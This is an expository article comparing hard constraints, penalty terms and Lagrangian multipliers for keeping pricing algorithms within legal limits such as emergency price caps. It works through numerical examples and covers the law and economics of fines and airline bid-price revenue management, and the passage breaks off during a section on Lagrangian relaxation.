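# Hard constraints and penalty terms for legal and ethical limits in pricing algorithms

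## What a pricing algorithm optimises, and three ways to limit it

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a seller's prices or recommends them to the person who does. Airlines, hotels, online shops, landlords and petrol stations use it. Many of these programs are pricing optimisers, which estimate how demand responds to price and then choose the prices that score highest on a stated objective, usually revenue or profit. Laws and customs restrict those prices. Many places cap increases during emergencies, most forbid competitors to fix prices together, and some forbid sellers to charge by sex or race. The owner of an optimiser has to express such limits in a form the software can compute with, and some forms let the software break a limit when doing so is profitable enough.

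The basic calculation is short. The software estimates demand from past sales at different prices, along with whatever else predicts sales (season, weather, rivals' prices). It then works out the expected profit at each candidate price and picks the price with the highest. If each unit costs the seller c, and the software expects to sell D(p) units at price p, it maximises

π(p) = (p − c) × D(p)

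For example, a hardware shop might buy torches at $10 each and use software that picks the price with the highest predicted profit. In an ordinary week, the software predicts 100 sales at $20, 80 at $25 and 50 at $30. The profits would be $1,000, $1,200 and $1,000, so it charges $25. Then a storm cuts the power, and the software predicts 200 sales at $25, 180 at $40, 120 at $60 and 70 at $80. The profits would now be $3,000, $5,400, $6,000 and $4,900, so it charges $60. No one programmed the software to exploit a blackout. The price rose because the same formula was applied to a new demand estimate.

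Price gouging is a steep rise in the price of something people need when they can't wait or go elsewhere. Another harm is price discrimination, charging customers different prices for the same thing when cost doesn't explain the difference. Much of it is lawful, and some of it, such as student discounts, is even popular. It can be unlawful when the differences follow a trait such as race or sex, and people often resent it even when it is lawful. For example, one neighbour might pay $25 for a torch while another pays $32 because her browsing history suggests that she rarely compares shops. A third harm is collusion-like pricing. If two petrol stations face each other across a road and each one's software matches any cut by the other within minutes, neither can win customers by cutting. Even if the owners have never spoken, both prices drift above the competitive benchmark (the Nash price),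 at which each seller does best given the other's price in a single round.

An optimiser that maximises only profit will avoid these harms only when they lower the profit it predicts. If angry customers stay away after the blackout, and the demand model picks that up, the optimiser will charge less next time. But this protection is only as good as the data, and it covers only the anger that costs the company money. Hughes (2019) describes a similar difficulty for human managers. If their primary duty is to shareholders, it may seem that they can justify departing from market prices only when doing so raises profit, as when a higher wage makes workers more loyal.

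### Three forms of limit

Suppose the law caps the price of the torch during an emergency at 10% above its ordinary level, which makes the cap L = $27.50. The owner could write that cap into the software as a hard constraint:

maximise π(p), subject to p ≤ L

A hard constraint defines which prices the software may choose at all. Sixty dollars is off the list, and it would stay off the list if it brought in six million. The owner could instead use a penalty term, an amount subtracted from the score when the price breaches the limit:

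maximise π(p) − w × max(0, p − L)

Now $60 stays on the list but gets a lower score, and the weight w sets how much extra profit each dollar above the cap must bring in to offset the penalty. If the owner chooses w beforehand and doesn't change it, the penalty is fixed. Whether the cap holds then depends on how w compares with what customers will pay that week.

The Lagrangian method, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, also puts a weight on the limit, but the weight moves:

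maximise π(p) − λ × (p − L), raising λ while p > L and lowering it, never below zero, while p < L

When the method works, λ settles at the value where the cap just holds. This value is the shadow price, the profit the shop would gain if the law loosened the cap by one small unit. While λ is still climbing, the price can exceed the cap, which is harmless in a simulation but may be an offence in a real shop.

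Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning engineers use fixed penalties too readily when a requirement is non-negotiable. They point out that a fixed penalty is just the Lagrangian method with the adjustment switched off. They object partly on practical grounds, describing a neural network that needed at least half its parameters at zero, for which finding a satisfactory weight took seven training runs. They also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability. In the form they criticise, the weight multiplies the restricted quantity itself, whether or not it has passed the limit, so L does not appear in the formula. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas an auditor can check a stated cap of $27.50. They exempt soft preferences and classical penalty methods that penalise only violations. The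 torch formula above penalises only violations and includes L, so the accountability objection applies to it less strongly, though someone can still quietly lower w.

How strong a limit needs to be depends on optimisation pressure, which is how much the optimiser gains by breaching or sidestepping the limit and how thoroughly it searches for ways to do so. In the ordinary week, the torch cap is under no pressure because the best price is already below it. In the blackout, a price of $27.50 would sell about 196 torches for a profit of $3,430, against $6,000 at $60, so a breach would add $2,570 in profit. A program that also sets delivery charges, minute by minute, will find ways around the cap that software comparing four torch prices once a week will miss.

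### Fines as expected costs

Lawmakers face the same choice. A statute can forbid an act or put a charge on it, and most statutes fall in between, forbidding the act but setting a finite fine. Law and economics scholars have long argued over whether a firm should treat such a statute as a constraint or as a penalty term.

The penalty reading goes back to the economist Becker (1968), who analysed crime without a special theory of criminal character. He assumed that offenders compare their gain with their expected loss. According to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on the theory, a person commits the offence if its expected utility is positive. For a firm that cares only about average profit, the expected loss is the probability of detection times the fine. If overcharging for torches carries a $10,000 fine and inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected fine is $2,000. The shop that gains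 $2,570 therefore breaks the cap, but it would have complied in a milder emergency where it could gain only $1,500. The fine works exactly like a fixed penalty, and the same arithmetic applies to fines in newer laws on surveillance pricing, which means setting prices from a shopper's personal data.

Becker mainly studied how much a state should spend on enforcement, and he found that the best amount rarely stops every offence. Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* describes the problem as choosing a detection probability and a punishment that minimise the sum of the damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the social cost of the punishment. Fines have almost no social cost because the money only changes hands. Suppose an offence does $10,000 of harm and the police detect half of all cases. With a fine of $20,000, an offender pays $10,000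 on average, which equals the harm. Someone who gains more than $10,000 will still offend, and by this accounting society is better off.

This account blurs a distinction that Cooter (1984) drew in *Prices and Sanctions*. A price is what people pay for doing something permitted, while a sanction is what they suffer for doing something forbidden. According to a summary of the argument by Living Economics, a person's costs jump at the legal line under a sanction but not under a price. Prices work well when the cost of complying varies a lot between firms, since those that can comply cheaply will do so and the others can pay. Sanctions depend more on putting the line in the right place. Some people will discount the sanction by the chance of detection and treat it as a price, but most will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so on this view the exact size of the penalty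 matters less.

That last step fails for software because π(p) doesn't include the habit of obeying reasonable laws. If the sanction is a flat $2,000 deduction for any price above $27.50, the optimiser will choose $60, which yields $4,000 after the deduction, over the cap, which yields $3,430. A flat sanction that is too small also does nothing to keep the price near the cap once the optimiser has exceeded it.

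### Whether a firm may simply pay the fine

Human managers make this calculation too. In 1994 United Parcel Service let its drivers run up more than $1.5 million in parking tickets in New York City. Few people would call that wicked, but if fines are only prices, it is hard to say how it differs from breaking safety law and paying the fines.

Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) accepted the implication in a footnote to *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, an article about takeovers, writing that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". This has a logic on Becker's premises. If the legislature has set the expected fine equal to the harm, a firm that pays has paid society what the legislature required.

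*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites evidence that expected fines are often far too low to make misconduct unprofitable. One estimate is that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are detected, and another is that the largest violations of the US Clean Air Act stay profitable after the fines. The paper also presents a theoretical model in which shareholders set a manager's pay to maximise profit net of fines. When the government raises fines on managers, the company can respond by giving the manager a larger equity stake or insurance against personal loss, which in some cases cancels the whole deterrent effect. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does show that a penalty that looks adequate today may not stay adequate,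 because the party that pays it can redesign the incentives around it.

Corporate law mostly rejects Easterbrook and Fischel's position. Moon (2026), in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, finds that even committed defenders of shareholder profit nearly all accept legality as a boundary. In Delaware, whose law governs roughly half of listed American companies, a court held in 2004 that managers may not run a company illegally even if they believe it will be profitable. A 2011 Delaware ruling concerned a coal company whose board had sanctioned safety violations that led to an explosion killing 29 miners. The judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Shareholders can't waive the duty to obey the law by contract, so in form it is a hard constraint.

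The duty is hard to enforce. Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, observes that the right to enforce it belongs to shareholders, who have an interest in the profits from lawbreaking. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark*, attribute part of the difficulty to Delaware's oversight duty, which combines protecting investors from their managers with promoting obedience to public law in a single standard that they call unstable. According to Moon, Nevada and the Cayman Islands have largely removed the lawsuits that give the duty its force, and a firm can incorporate there without moving its operations. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* considers a firm whose rivals accept light penalties as a cost of business. The burden of obeying is arguably unfair to that firm, and the paper treats whether this unfairness excuses a breach as a difficult question.

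Easterbrook and Fischel's line is therefore wrong as a statement of Delaware law, but it is hard to fault as a prediction of what a profit-maximiser does when expected fines are low and nobody else enforces the rule. An optimiser with a fine in its objective is closer to a pure profit-maximiser than any board of directors.

### The day-care experiment

Both readings assume that a fine at least reduces the behaviour it penalises. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where it didn't. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and the contract with parents did not specify what would happen if they came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centres picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child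 for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After its removal (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

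Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't show which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. They had not known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and might have feared losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen a teacher's staying late as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Under the fine they came to see the extra time as a service for sale, and they still saw it that way after the fine ended and the price was zero. If the second explanation is right, putting a number on a breach can destroy an unwritten restraint. The owner of a pricing optimiser may lose such a restraint in this way, although the optimiser itself never had one.

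The fine was small, so the result may not apply to larger ones. In Israel at the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

The main objection to generalising comes from Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), who rebuilt the study as a set of survey experiments in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Participants recruited through MTurk, Amazon's online labour marketplace, read short scenarios and reported what they would do. Fines deterred them, and they said they would return to their original behaviour when the fine ended. There was very little sign that the fine had crowded out social motives. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what parents did. But the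 field evidence covers only ten centres in one part of one city, with one small fine, so it shows that a fine can backfire without showing how often this happens.

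## The three forms compared on one price cap

The software in the torch example compared a short list of prices. With a demand formula in place of the list, it is possible to calculate exactly what each form of limit does. Suppose the same shop sells packs of batteries that cost it $2 each. On an ordinary day the software predicts sales of 100 − 10p packs at a price of p dollars, and profit is highest at $6. In an emergency the prediction rises to 200 − 10p, and the profit becomes

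π(p) = (p − 2) × (200 − 10p) = −10p² + 220p − 400

The slope of this curve, 220 − 20p, is the rate at which profit grows as the price rises. It reaches zero at $11, where the shop sells 90 packs and earns $810. A legal cap of 10% above the ordinary price would be $6.60.

With the cap as a hard constraint, the software considers only prices up to $6.60. At $6.60, profit is still rising by 220 − 132 = 88 dollars per dollar of price, so the software charges $6.60, sells 134 packs and earns $616.40. This rate of 88 is the shadow price of the cap. If the law loosened the cap by ten cents, the shop would earn $8.70 more, close to the $8.80 expected at that rate. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the general result that when the best achievable value changes smoothly with a limit, the multiplier on the limit equals the rate of change. The multiplier is zero when the best choice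 falls short of the limit. On an ordinary day the shop charges $6 anyway, so a looser cap would not raise its profit. Airlines use the same quantity to value a seat.

### Linear, quadratic and flat penalties

A linear penalty subtracts w dollars from the score for each dollar above the cap. Above $6.60, the slope of the score is then 220 − 20p − w, so the highest-scoring price is 11 − w/20 or the cap, whichever is higher. If w is 40, that price is $9.00. The shop earns $770 there, and the $96 penalty reduces the score to 674, which is still higher than the 616.40 at the cap. Any w of 88 or more keeps the price at $6.60.

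A penalty is exact if some finite weight reproduces the constrained answer. For the linear penalty, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier (Nocedal and Wright, 2006, *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*), so the owner needs to know the shadow price or at least overestimate it. Overestimating does no harm in the battery problem because the penalty is zero at every lawful price. It can cause problems for software that learns by trial and error. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, large weights can make the learning signal noisy and the behaviour too cautious.

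A quadratic penalty subtracts w × (p − 6.60)². Setting the slope of the score to zero gives

breach = 88 / (20 + 2w)

With a squared penalty, a weight of 100 gives a price of $7.00, which is 40 cents above the cap, and a weight of 1,000 gives $6.64. The breach shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for a very small breach is much smaller than the profit it adds. At a weight of 100, the first cent above the cap adds one cent of penalty and about 88 cents of profit. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) describes a squared penalty as flat at the edge of the permitted region and a linear one as having a kink there, which lets a finite weight outweigh the profit from a breach. Shops price in whole cents, however, so in practice a weight above about 8,790 would give exactly $6.60.

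The difference also appears in neural networks. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) describes training a network to classify handwritten digits while meeting constraints on how well it reconstructs the images. With the quadratic penalty, the network had difficulty satisfying many of the constraints, even when the starting weight was large. In every test but one, at least one setting of the linear penalty produced higher accuracy and satisfied more constraints. The exception was a setting where the quadratic penalty did little to enforce the constraints.

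A flat fine subtracts the same amount from profit for any price above the cap, so the software compares $810 minus the fine with $616.40. The two profits differ by $193.60, so a fine of $193 leaves the price at $11, the same as with no limit, while a fine of $194 lowers it to $6.60.

### When the profit from a breach grows

Suppose the emergency gets worse and predicted demand rises to 400 − 10p. The profit-maximising price is $21, which earns $3,610. The hard cap still keeps the price at $6.60, which earns $1,536.40, but the slope of profit at the cap has risen from 88 to 288.

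| Form of limit | Price at demand 200 − 10p | Price at demand 400 − 10p |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $21.00 |
| Hard constraint at $6.60 | $6.60 | $6.60 |
| Linear penalty, weight 40 | $9.00 | $19.00 |
| Linear penalty, weight 100 | $6.60 | $16.00 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 100 | $7.00 | $7.91 |
| Flat fine of $150 | $11.00 | $21.00 |
| Flat fine of $500 | $6.60 | $21.00 |

In the milder emergency, the linear penalty with a weight of 100 gave the same result as a hard constraint. An owner who tested it then would have seen $6.60 every time and had no warning of the $16 price. The same goes for the $500 fine. A test at one level of demand can't show whether the limit will hold at other levels or the penalty is just large enough at that one.

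The quadratic penalty never held the cap, but it does much better than the linear one when demand jumps. Its penalty per extra dollar rises with the size of the breach, so it grows stiffer as higher demand pushes the price further over the cap. This difference in shape matters more than the fact that both weights equal 100, since the weights are in different units. If the owner doesn't know how high demand could go and can tolerate a price a few cents over the cap but not a few dollars, the quadratic penalty may be safer, though even a few cents over a legal cap is still a breach.

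### A weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method removes the need to guess the shadow price. The software starts with a weight of zero, picks its best price at that weight, and then updates the weight by a step size s times the breach:

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (p − 6.60))

In the milder emergency, the best price at weight λ is 11 − λ/20. With s = 10, the first five rounds are:

| Round | Weight λ | Price | Breach |
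|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $11.00 | $4.40 |
| 2 | 44 | $8.80 | $2.20 |
| 3 | 66 | $7.70 | $1.10 |
| 4 | 77 | $7.15 | $0.55 |
| 5 | 82.5 | $6.875 | $0.275 |

The breach halves each round, and the weight approaches 88 although nobody calculated that number beforehand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". But the price charged doesn't come within a cent of the cap until the tenth round. If each round were a day of real trading, customers would have paid about $884 above the cap in the first five days.

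A larger step can make prices settle more slowly or not at all. With s = 20, the second price happens to be exactly $6.60. With s = 30, the prices run $11.00, $4.40, $7.70, $6.05, alternating above and below the cap before they settle. With s = 40, they alternate between $11.00 and $2.20 forever.

This is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute breaches during training to such oscillation and overshoot. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated total of past breaches, so they add terms for the size of the current breach and how fast it is changing, which damp the oscillation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the lag between a change in behaviour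 and the multiplier's response, which makes the penalty too small and then too large. The damped updates add settings to tune and, they say, often do no better than the ordinary update. They instead add a quadratic penalty that responds to a breach at once, while the multiplier is still adjusting.

Adjusting the weight helps when demand changes. Suppose λ has settled at 88 and demand jumps to 400 − 10p. With s = 10, the price rises to $16.60, then falls to $11.60, $9.10 and $7.85, approaching the $6.60 cap again as λ climbs toward 288. The fixed linear weight of 100 would have kept the price at $16 throughout the emergency. But with daily updates, the adjusting weight would still leave the price $1.25 above the cap on the fourth day, and some emergencies are over by then.

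Running the rounds in simulation avoids the overcharging, but the software doesn't need them for a single cap because it can search only the prices up to $6.60. Ramirez and colleagues similarly recommend staying inside the permitted set directly when it is simple enough, and using multipliers for large problems without such structure. In pricing, multipliers are more useful for limits that apply to many prices jointly, such as a cap on an average.

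### Caps on the average and caps on each sale

An averaged cap is easy to write by accident. Suppose half of all days are ordinary and half are (milder) emergencies, and the owner requires the average daily price to be at most $6.60. The software can now trade one kind of day against the other. It does best when an extra dollar on the price adds the same profit on both:

120 − 20 × (ordinary price) = 220 − 20 × (emergency price)

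The emergency price must therefore be $5 higher than the ordinary one, and the two must average $6.60, so the ordinary price is $4.10 and the emergency price is $9.10. The shop gives up some profit on ordinary days so that it can overcharge in emergencies. Over one day of each kind it earns $897.80, compared with $776.40 if the cap applied to each sale. Customers buy more packs in the emergency (109 against 59), so the average price per pack sold is about $7.34, even though the two prices average exactly $6.60, as the cap requires.

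Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, point out the same cancellation in learning algorithms. Earlier methods guaranteed that the sum of p − L over many rounds would stay small, but rounds under the limit count as negative breaches and offset the positive ones. Counting max(0, p − L) instead clips negative breaches to zero, so they can't cancel breaches on other days. If the average of this quantity must be zero, every day must be within the cap, and the prices return to $6.00 and $6.60. Their algorithm also squares the clipped breach, so that large breaches count for more. For one smooth constraint and a long enough run, it bounds each single breach by an amount that shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

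A similar problem arises in safe reinforcement learning, which traditionally limits the expected total of some cost over a whole run. Zhang and colleagues note that a system can meet such a limit while breaking the rule at particular moments. They also find that using one multiplier for every situation makes behaviour too cautious where there is little danger and leaves it unsafe where there is a lot. The same happens with the batteries, where a single weight of 38 on the price, applied every day, produces exactly $4.10 and $9.10. The right weights are zero on ordinary days and 88 in the emergency. Setting separate weights is easy for two kinds of day, but a system with a continuous range of situations would need infinitely many multipliers, which Zhang and colleagues approximate with a neural network.

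Some rules do set an averaged limit. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) cites a European standard for buildings that permits 5% of the time outside the comfort limits. A heating controller that never left those limits would be stricter than the standard requires. The standard counts time in breach, so a very comfortable morning can't offset an overheated afternoon. An emergency price cap, however, usually protects each buyer, so low battery prices the week before don't make up for charging someone $9.10.

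### Where no fixed weight gives the right answer

The fixed penalties that Ramirez and colleagues criticise apply to the whole price, so the software would maximise π(p) − w × p. Unlike the penalties above, this formula penalises a price of $5 as well as one of $9. In the milder emergency, a weight of 88 gives $6.60 but a weight of 100 now gives $6.00, so overestimating the weight is no longer harmless. On an ordinary day, a weight of 88 would lower the price to $1.60, which is less than the shop pays for the batteries.

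At least the right weight exists here. Ramirez and colleagues prove that it does for convex problems, provided the constrained solution has multipliers and isn't at the edge of the search range. (A minimisation problem is convex, roughly, if its objective and limits all curve upwards like a bowl. Maximising the batteries' profit curve is the same problem turned upside down.) Outside convex problems there may be no right weight at all, and they show this with a very small example. Choose x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57) so as to

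minimise cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

Take ε = 0.5. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best permitted x is the largest one, π/6 or about 0.524, where the cosine is 0.866. The fixed-weight version drops the limit and minimises

cos(x) + c × sin(x)

Over this range the curve is an arch for every weight c, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. Its height is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, double the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit with far more room than it needs but gives the worst possible cosine. The two ends tie when c is exactly 1. Using the true multiplier, about 0.577, doesn't help, because at that weight the correct answer is at the top of the arch, the worst point in the range.

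*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) is the source of this example and illustrates it with a plot of every achievable combination of the two quantities. The weighted sum acts as a tilted surface on which a pebble rolls downhill, and changing the weight changes the tilt. If the trade-off curve bulges downhill, the pebble can come to rest anywhere along it, depending on the tilt, but if the curve bulges uphill, the pebble always rolls to one of the two ends. An engineer who sees only the total score may then conclude that the weight needs more tuning, and drawing the curve to check is practically impossible for a real model.

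This result does not apply to penalties on violations, which Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their critique. Minimising cos(x) + w × max(0, sin(x) − 0.5) does give 0.524, as long as w is above about 1.73. But that is three times the multiplier, whereas for the batteries a weight equal to the multiplier was enough. The theorem from Nocedal and Wright guarantees only a local solution, meaning one that is better than the points near it. With a weight between 0.577 and 1.73, 0.524 is a local solution, but the breach at the far end of the range scores better. A program that searches the whole range will find that breach, while one that moves in small steps from a lawful starting point might never find it.

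A price can behave like this when a few customers would pay far more than the rest. Suppose that on an ordinary day ten clinics also need one pack each and would pay up to $50. The best price for serving everyone is $6.50, which earns a profit of $202.50. Selling only to the clinics at $50 earns $480. At $6.50 the price is below the cap, so the cap's shadow price is zero and no penalty seems necessary. But if the linear penalty's weight is less than about 6.4, the software jumps to $50.

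### Tuning experiments and their limits

To show how hard fixed weights are to set, Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and required it to give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Only half the points belonged to that class, so meeting the requirement had to reduce accuracy somewhat. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the Lagrangian method.

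No fixed weight came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights left the probability between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. It missed with the five smallest, which hadn't moved the multiplier far enough by the end of training. When it hit the target, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

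The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the fixed weights of 1 and 2.15 on the grid. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that works. This experiment is therefore evidence that only a narrow range of weights works, while the cosine example is evidence that sometimes no weight does. The Lagrangian method also had trouble with the cosine example. With the plain update, it oscillated or got stuck at one end. With a damped update that also reacts to the current breach, it found the right answer at all eight limits tested. The extra computing was about 5% per run on the classifier and under 2% on a larger network.

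They also take up five objections to their own position. One concerns soft preferences, which they exempt. A shop that would rather not change its prices too often has no threshold in mind, so a penalty describes what it wants better than an invented limit would. They grant two more objections, that fixed penalties are convenient and that they are often good enough, but answer that an acceptable compromise is different from meeting a requirement. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, but see this as a reason to improve the methods.

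The last objection is that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness, which is true but doesn't much help an owner who has to comply. How much this matters in pricing depends on what the limit restricts. A cap of $6.60 applies directly to the price the software sets, so it holds for every customer. But whether the gap between the average prices paid in two neighbourhoods stays within a limit depends on who buys and when, so meeting that limit on last year's data doesn't guarantee meeting it in the future.

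### What a hard constraint costs

Hard constraints can contradict each other. Suppose the wholesale price of batteries rises to $7 during the emergency, and the owner has also set the software never to sell below cost. No price can satisfy both that rule and the $6.60 cap. A solver would report that the problem has no solution, and a person would have to decide whether the shop stops selling batteries in a blackout. The Lagrangian method signals the conflict less directly, through a multiplier that never stops growing, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful diagnostic. Penalties give no signal. With equal and very large quadratic penalties on the two limits, the software would settle near $6.80, which is above the cap and below cost. The shop would keep selling batteries without anyone having decided that it should, though that might be what everyone wants in a blackout.

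A second problem is false precision. The constraint treats $6.61 the same as $60, although charging $6.61 instead of $6.60 costs each customer one cent more and earns the shop an extra 88 cents in total. It also treats $6.60 as no worse than $6, so whenever the cap binds, the software charges exactly the cap. And the cap is only as precise as the ordinary price it is based on. If a careful review of past sales showed that the ordinary price was $5.80 instead of $6, the cap would be $6.38, and software charging $6.60 would exceed the legal limit on every sale while its records showed no violations.

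The constraint also has to measure the right quantity. If the shop adds a $4.40 handling fee that the software doesn't count as part of the price, each customer pays $11 and the shop earns the full $810. A penalty on the price would miss the fee too, but a hard cap gives the software a stronger incentive to find one than a weak penalty does, because the software can't openly exceed the cap. In the milder emergency, the fee is worth $193.60 a day. When demand rises to 400 − 10p, a $14.40 fee is worth $2,073.60.

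## Shadow prices in airline seat pricing

Airlines set prices under a limit that is physical rather than legal, the number of seats on the plane. An unsold seat is worth nothing after take-off, but a seat sold cheaply in March can't be sold in May to someone who would pay three times as much. Revenue management is the practice of deciding which bookings to accept, and at what fares, when capacity is fixed. United Airlines' slides on the subject, *UP from the Abyss* (2022), include a route with nine fare classes from $600 down to $50. Software and analysts use past bookings to decide which classes are open on each flight. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that airlines have begun using AI to reprice seats in real time, which leaves fewer bargain fares on busy routes.

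A common method puts a threshold, the bid price, on each leg (a single flight between two airports). If the bid price on a leg is $150, the airline closes the $100 and $50 classes and sells the rest. For a trip with several legs, the airline accepts a booking only if every leg has a free seat and the fare covers the sum of the bid prices. Simpson proposed this at MIT in 1989, and *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management* (Talluri and van Ryzin, 1998) described it as fast becoming the usual way to control connecting journeys.

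### The network linear programme

The simplest way to find bid prices is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and limits are all weighted sums. Write f for the fare of each trip j, d for the expected number of requests, y for the number of bookings the airline plans to accept, and c for the seats on each leg i. The airline should

maximise Σ fⱼyⱼ over all trips, subject to Σ yⱼ ≤ cᵢ over the trips that use leg i, and 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ

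Take an airline that flies from A to B and on to C, with 100 seats on each leg.

| Trip | Fare | Expected requests | Bookings in the best plan | Sum of bid prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $200 | 70 | 70 | $150 |
| B to C | $150 | 80 | 70 | $150 |
| A to C | $300 | 60 | 30 | $300 |

The best plan carries 30 through passengers and earns $33,500. It carries no more than 30 because each additional one would bring in $300 but displace two local passengers who together pay $350. With fewer than 30, some seats from A to B would be empty.

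Every linear programme comes with a second one, its dual, which solves for the prices of the limits instead of the quantities:

minimise Σ cᵢμᵢ + Σ dⱼνⱼ, subject to Σ μᵢ + νⱼ ≥ fⱼ over the legs that trip j uses, with no μ or ν below zero

Here μ is the bid price of a leg and ν is the value of one more request for a trip. The solution is $150 for each leg and $50 for an extra A-to-B request, which gives 100 × 150 + 100 × 150 + 70 × 50 = $33,500, the same as the revenue. Each bid price equals the revenue gained from one more seat on that leg. An extra seat from B to C would go to one more $150 passenger. An extra seat from A to B would let the airline replace a $150 local passenger from B to C with a $300 through passenger, a gain of $150.

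If someone offers $250 to fly from A to C, the airline refuses because the seats on the two legs are together worth $300, though it would accept $250 for A to B alone.

Bid prices don't settle every booking, however. All three fares in the table cover their bid prices, two of them exactly. If the through passengers all booked first and the airline never updated its bid prices, it would accept all 60 and earn only $32,000. Solving the programme again after the first 30 helps, but it can produce more than one valid set of bid prices. The best plan now takes no more through passengers, yet any A-to-B bid price from $150 to $200 solves the dual. At $151 the airline stops accepting through passengers, but at $150 it keeps accepting them and loses $50 on each. *Degeneracy in Network Revenue Management* finds that such multiple solutions are frequent and can let low-value bookings take seats needed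 for more valuable ones later.

### The price of an obligation

If a public authority requires the airline to carry at least 40 through passengers, perhaps because C has no other link to A, the best plan becomes 60 local passengers on each leg and 40 through passengers, and revenue falls to $33,000. Each of the ten extra through passengers reduces revenue by $50, so the obligation's shadow price is $50. The bid price from A to B rises to $200, because an extra seat there would now go to a local passenger paying $200. A through booking has to cover $350, but it gets a $50 credit for helping to meet the obligation, so the $300 fare is just high enough and the $250 fare is still too low.

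At $50 per passenger, the obligation costs the airline $500 per trip, and raising it from 40 to 50 passengers would cost another $500. Shadow prices also show which limits bind. An obligation to carry 25 through passengers would have a shadow price of zero, because the airline would carry 30 without it. The $50 figure applies only between 30 and 60 passengers. Above 60, the programme has no solution, because only 60 people are expected to ask for through seats.

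A bid price of zero also needs careful interpretation. Talluri and van Ryzin point out that the linear programme uses only average demand, so it puts a bid price of zero on any leg with fewer expected passengers than seats, even if the flight fills up on busy days. They also note that a bid price can be a good threshold for accepting bookings without being a good estimate of a seat's value. If the highest-paying customers always booked first, the airline should accept everyone in order, so a bid price of zero would give the right decisions even though the seats would still be worth something. A multiplier that leads to good booking decisions may therefore be a poor figure to report as the cost of compliance.

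The more serious mistake is to treat the shadow price as the price of permission to break the limit. Fifty dollars is what the airline gains by leaving one through passenger behind. It leaves out the harm to the passenger, who may miss a hospital appointment, and to the town at C. A manager who sees it beside a fine of $40 per missing passenger may conclude that the airline can ignore the obligation as long as it pays the $40. In Cooter's terms, the manager would be treating a sanction as a price. The gain also changes with the market, as it did with the batteries. If a trade fair in B raises the local fare from A to $300, the gain triples to $150 and a $60 fine is no longer enough to deter the airline.

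Even as a penalty weight, the shadow price works badly on its own. If the owner adds a $49 bonus to the score for every through passenger, the software still plans for 30, while a $51 bonus makes it plan for 60. At exactly $50, every number from 30 to 60 scores the same, so no bonus reliably produces 40. A penalty of more than $50 for each passenger short of 40 does produce it, until the trade fair.

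### Lagrangian relaxation and the duality gap

The linear programme ignores chance and the order in which requests arrive. An exact method would work out the best decision for every combination of seats left at each moment before departure. Two legs with 100 seats each have 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, and 20 such legs have about 10⁴⁰.

Lagrangian relaxation makes such problems easier to solve by removing the constraints that make them hard and penalizing violations instead. In *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, a reprint of a 1981 review, Fisher (2004) attributes the method's success to the observation, made in the 1970s, that many hard problems are easy ones complicated by a few side constraints.

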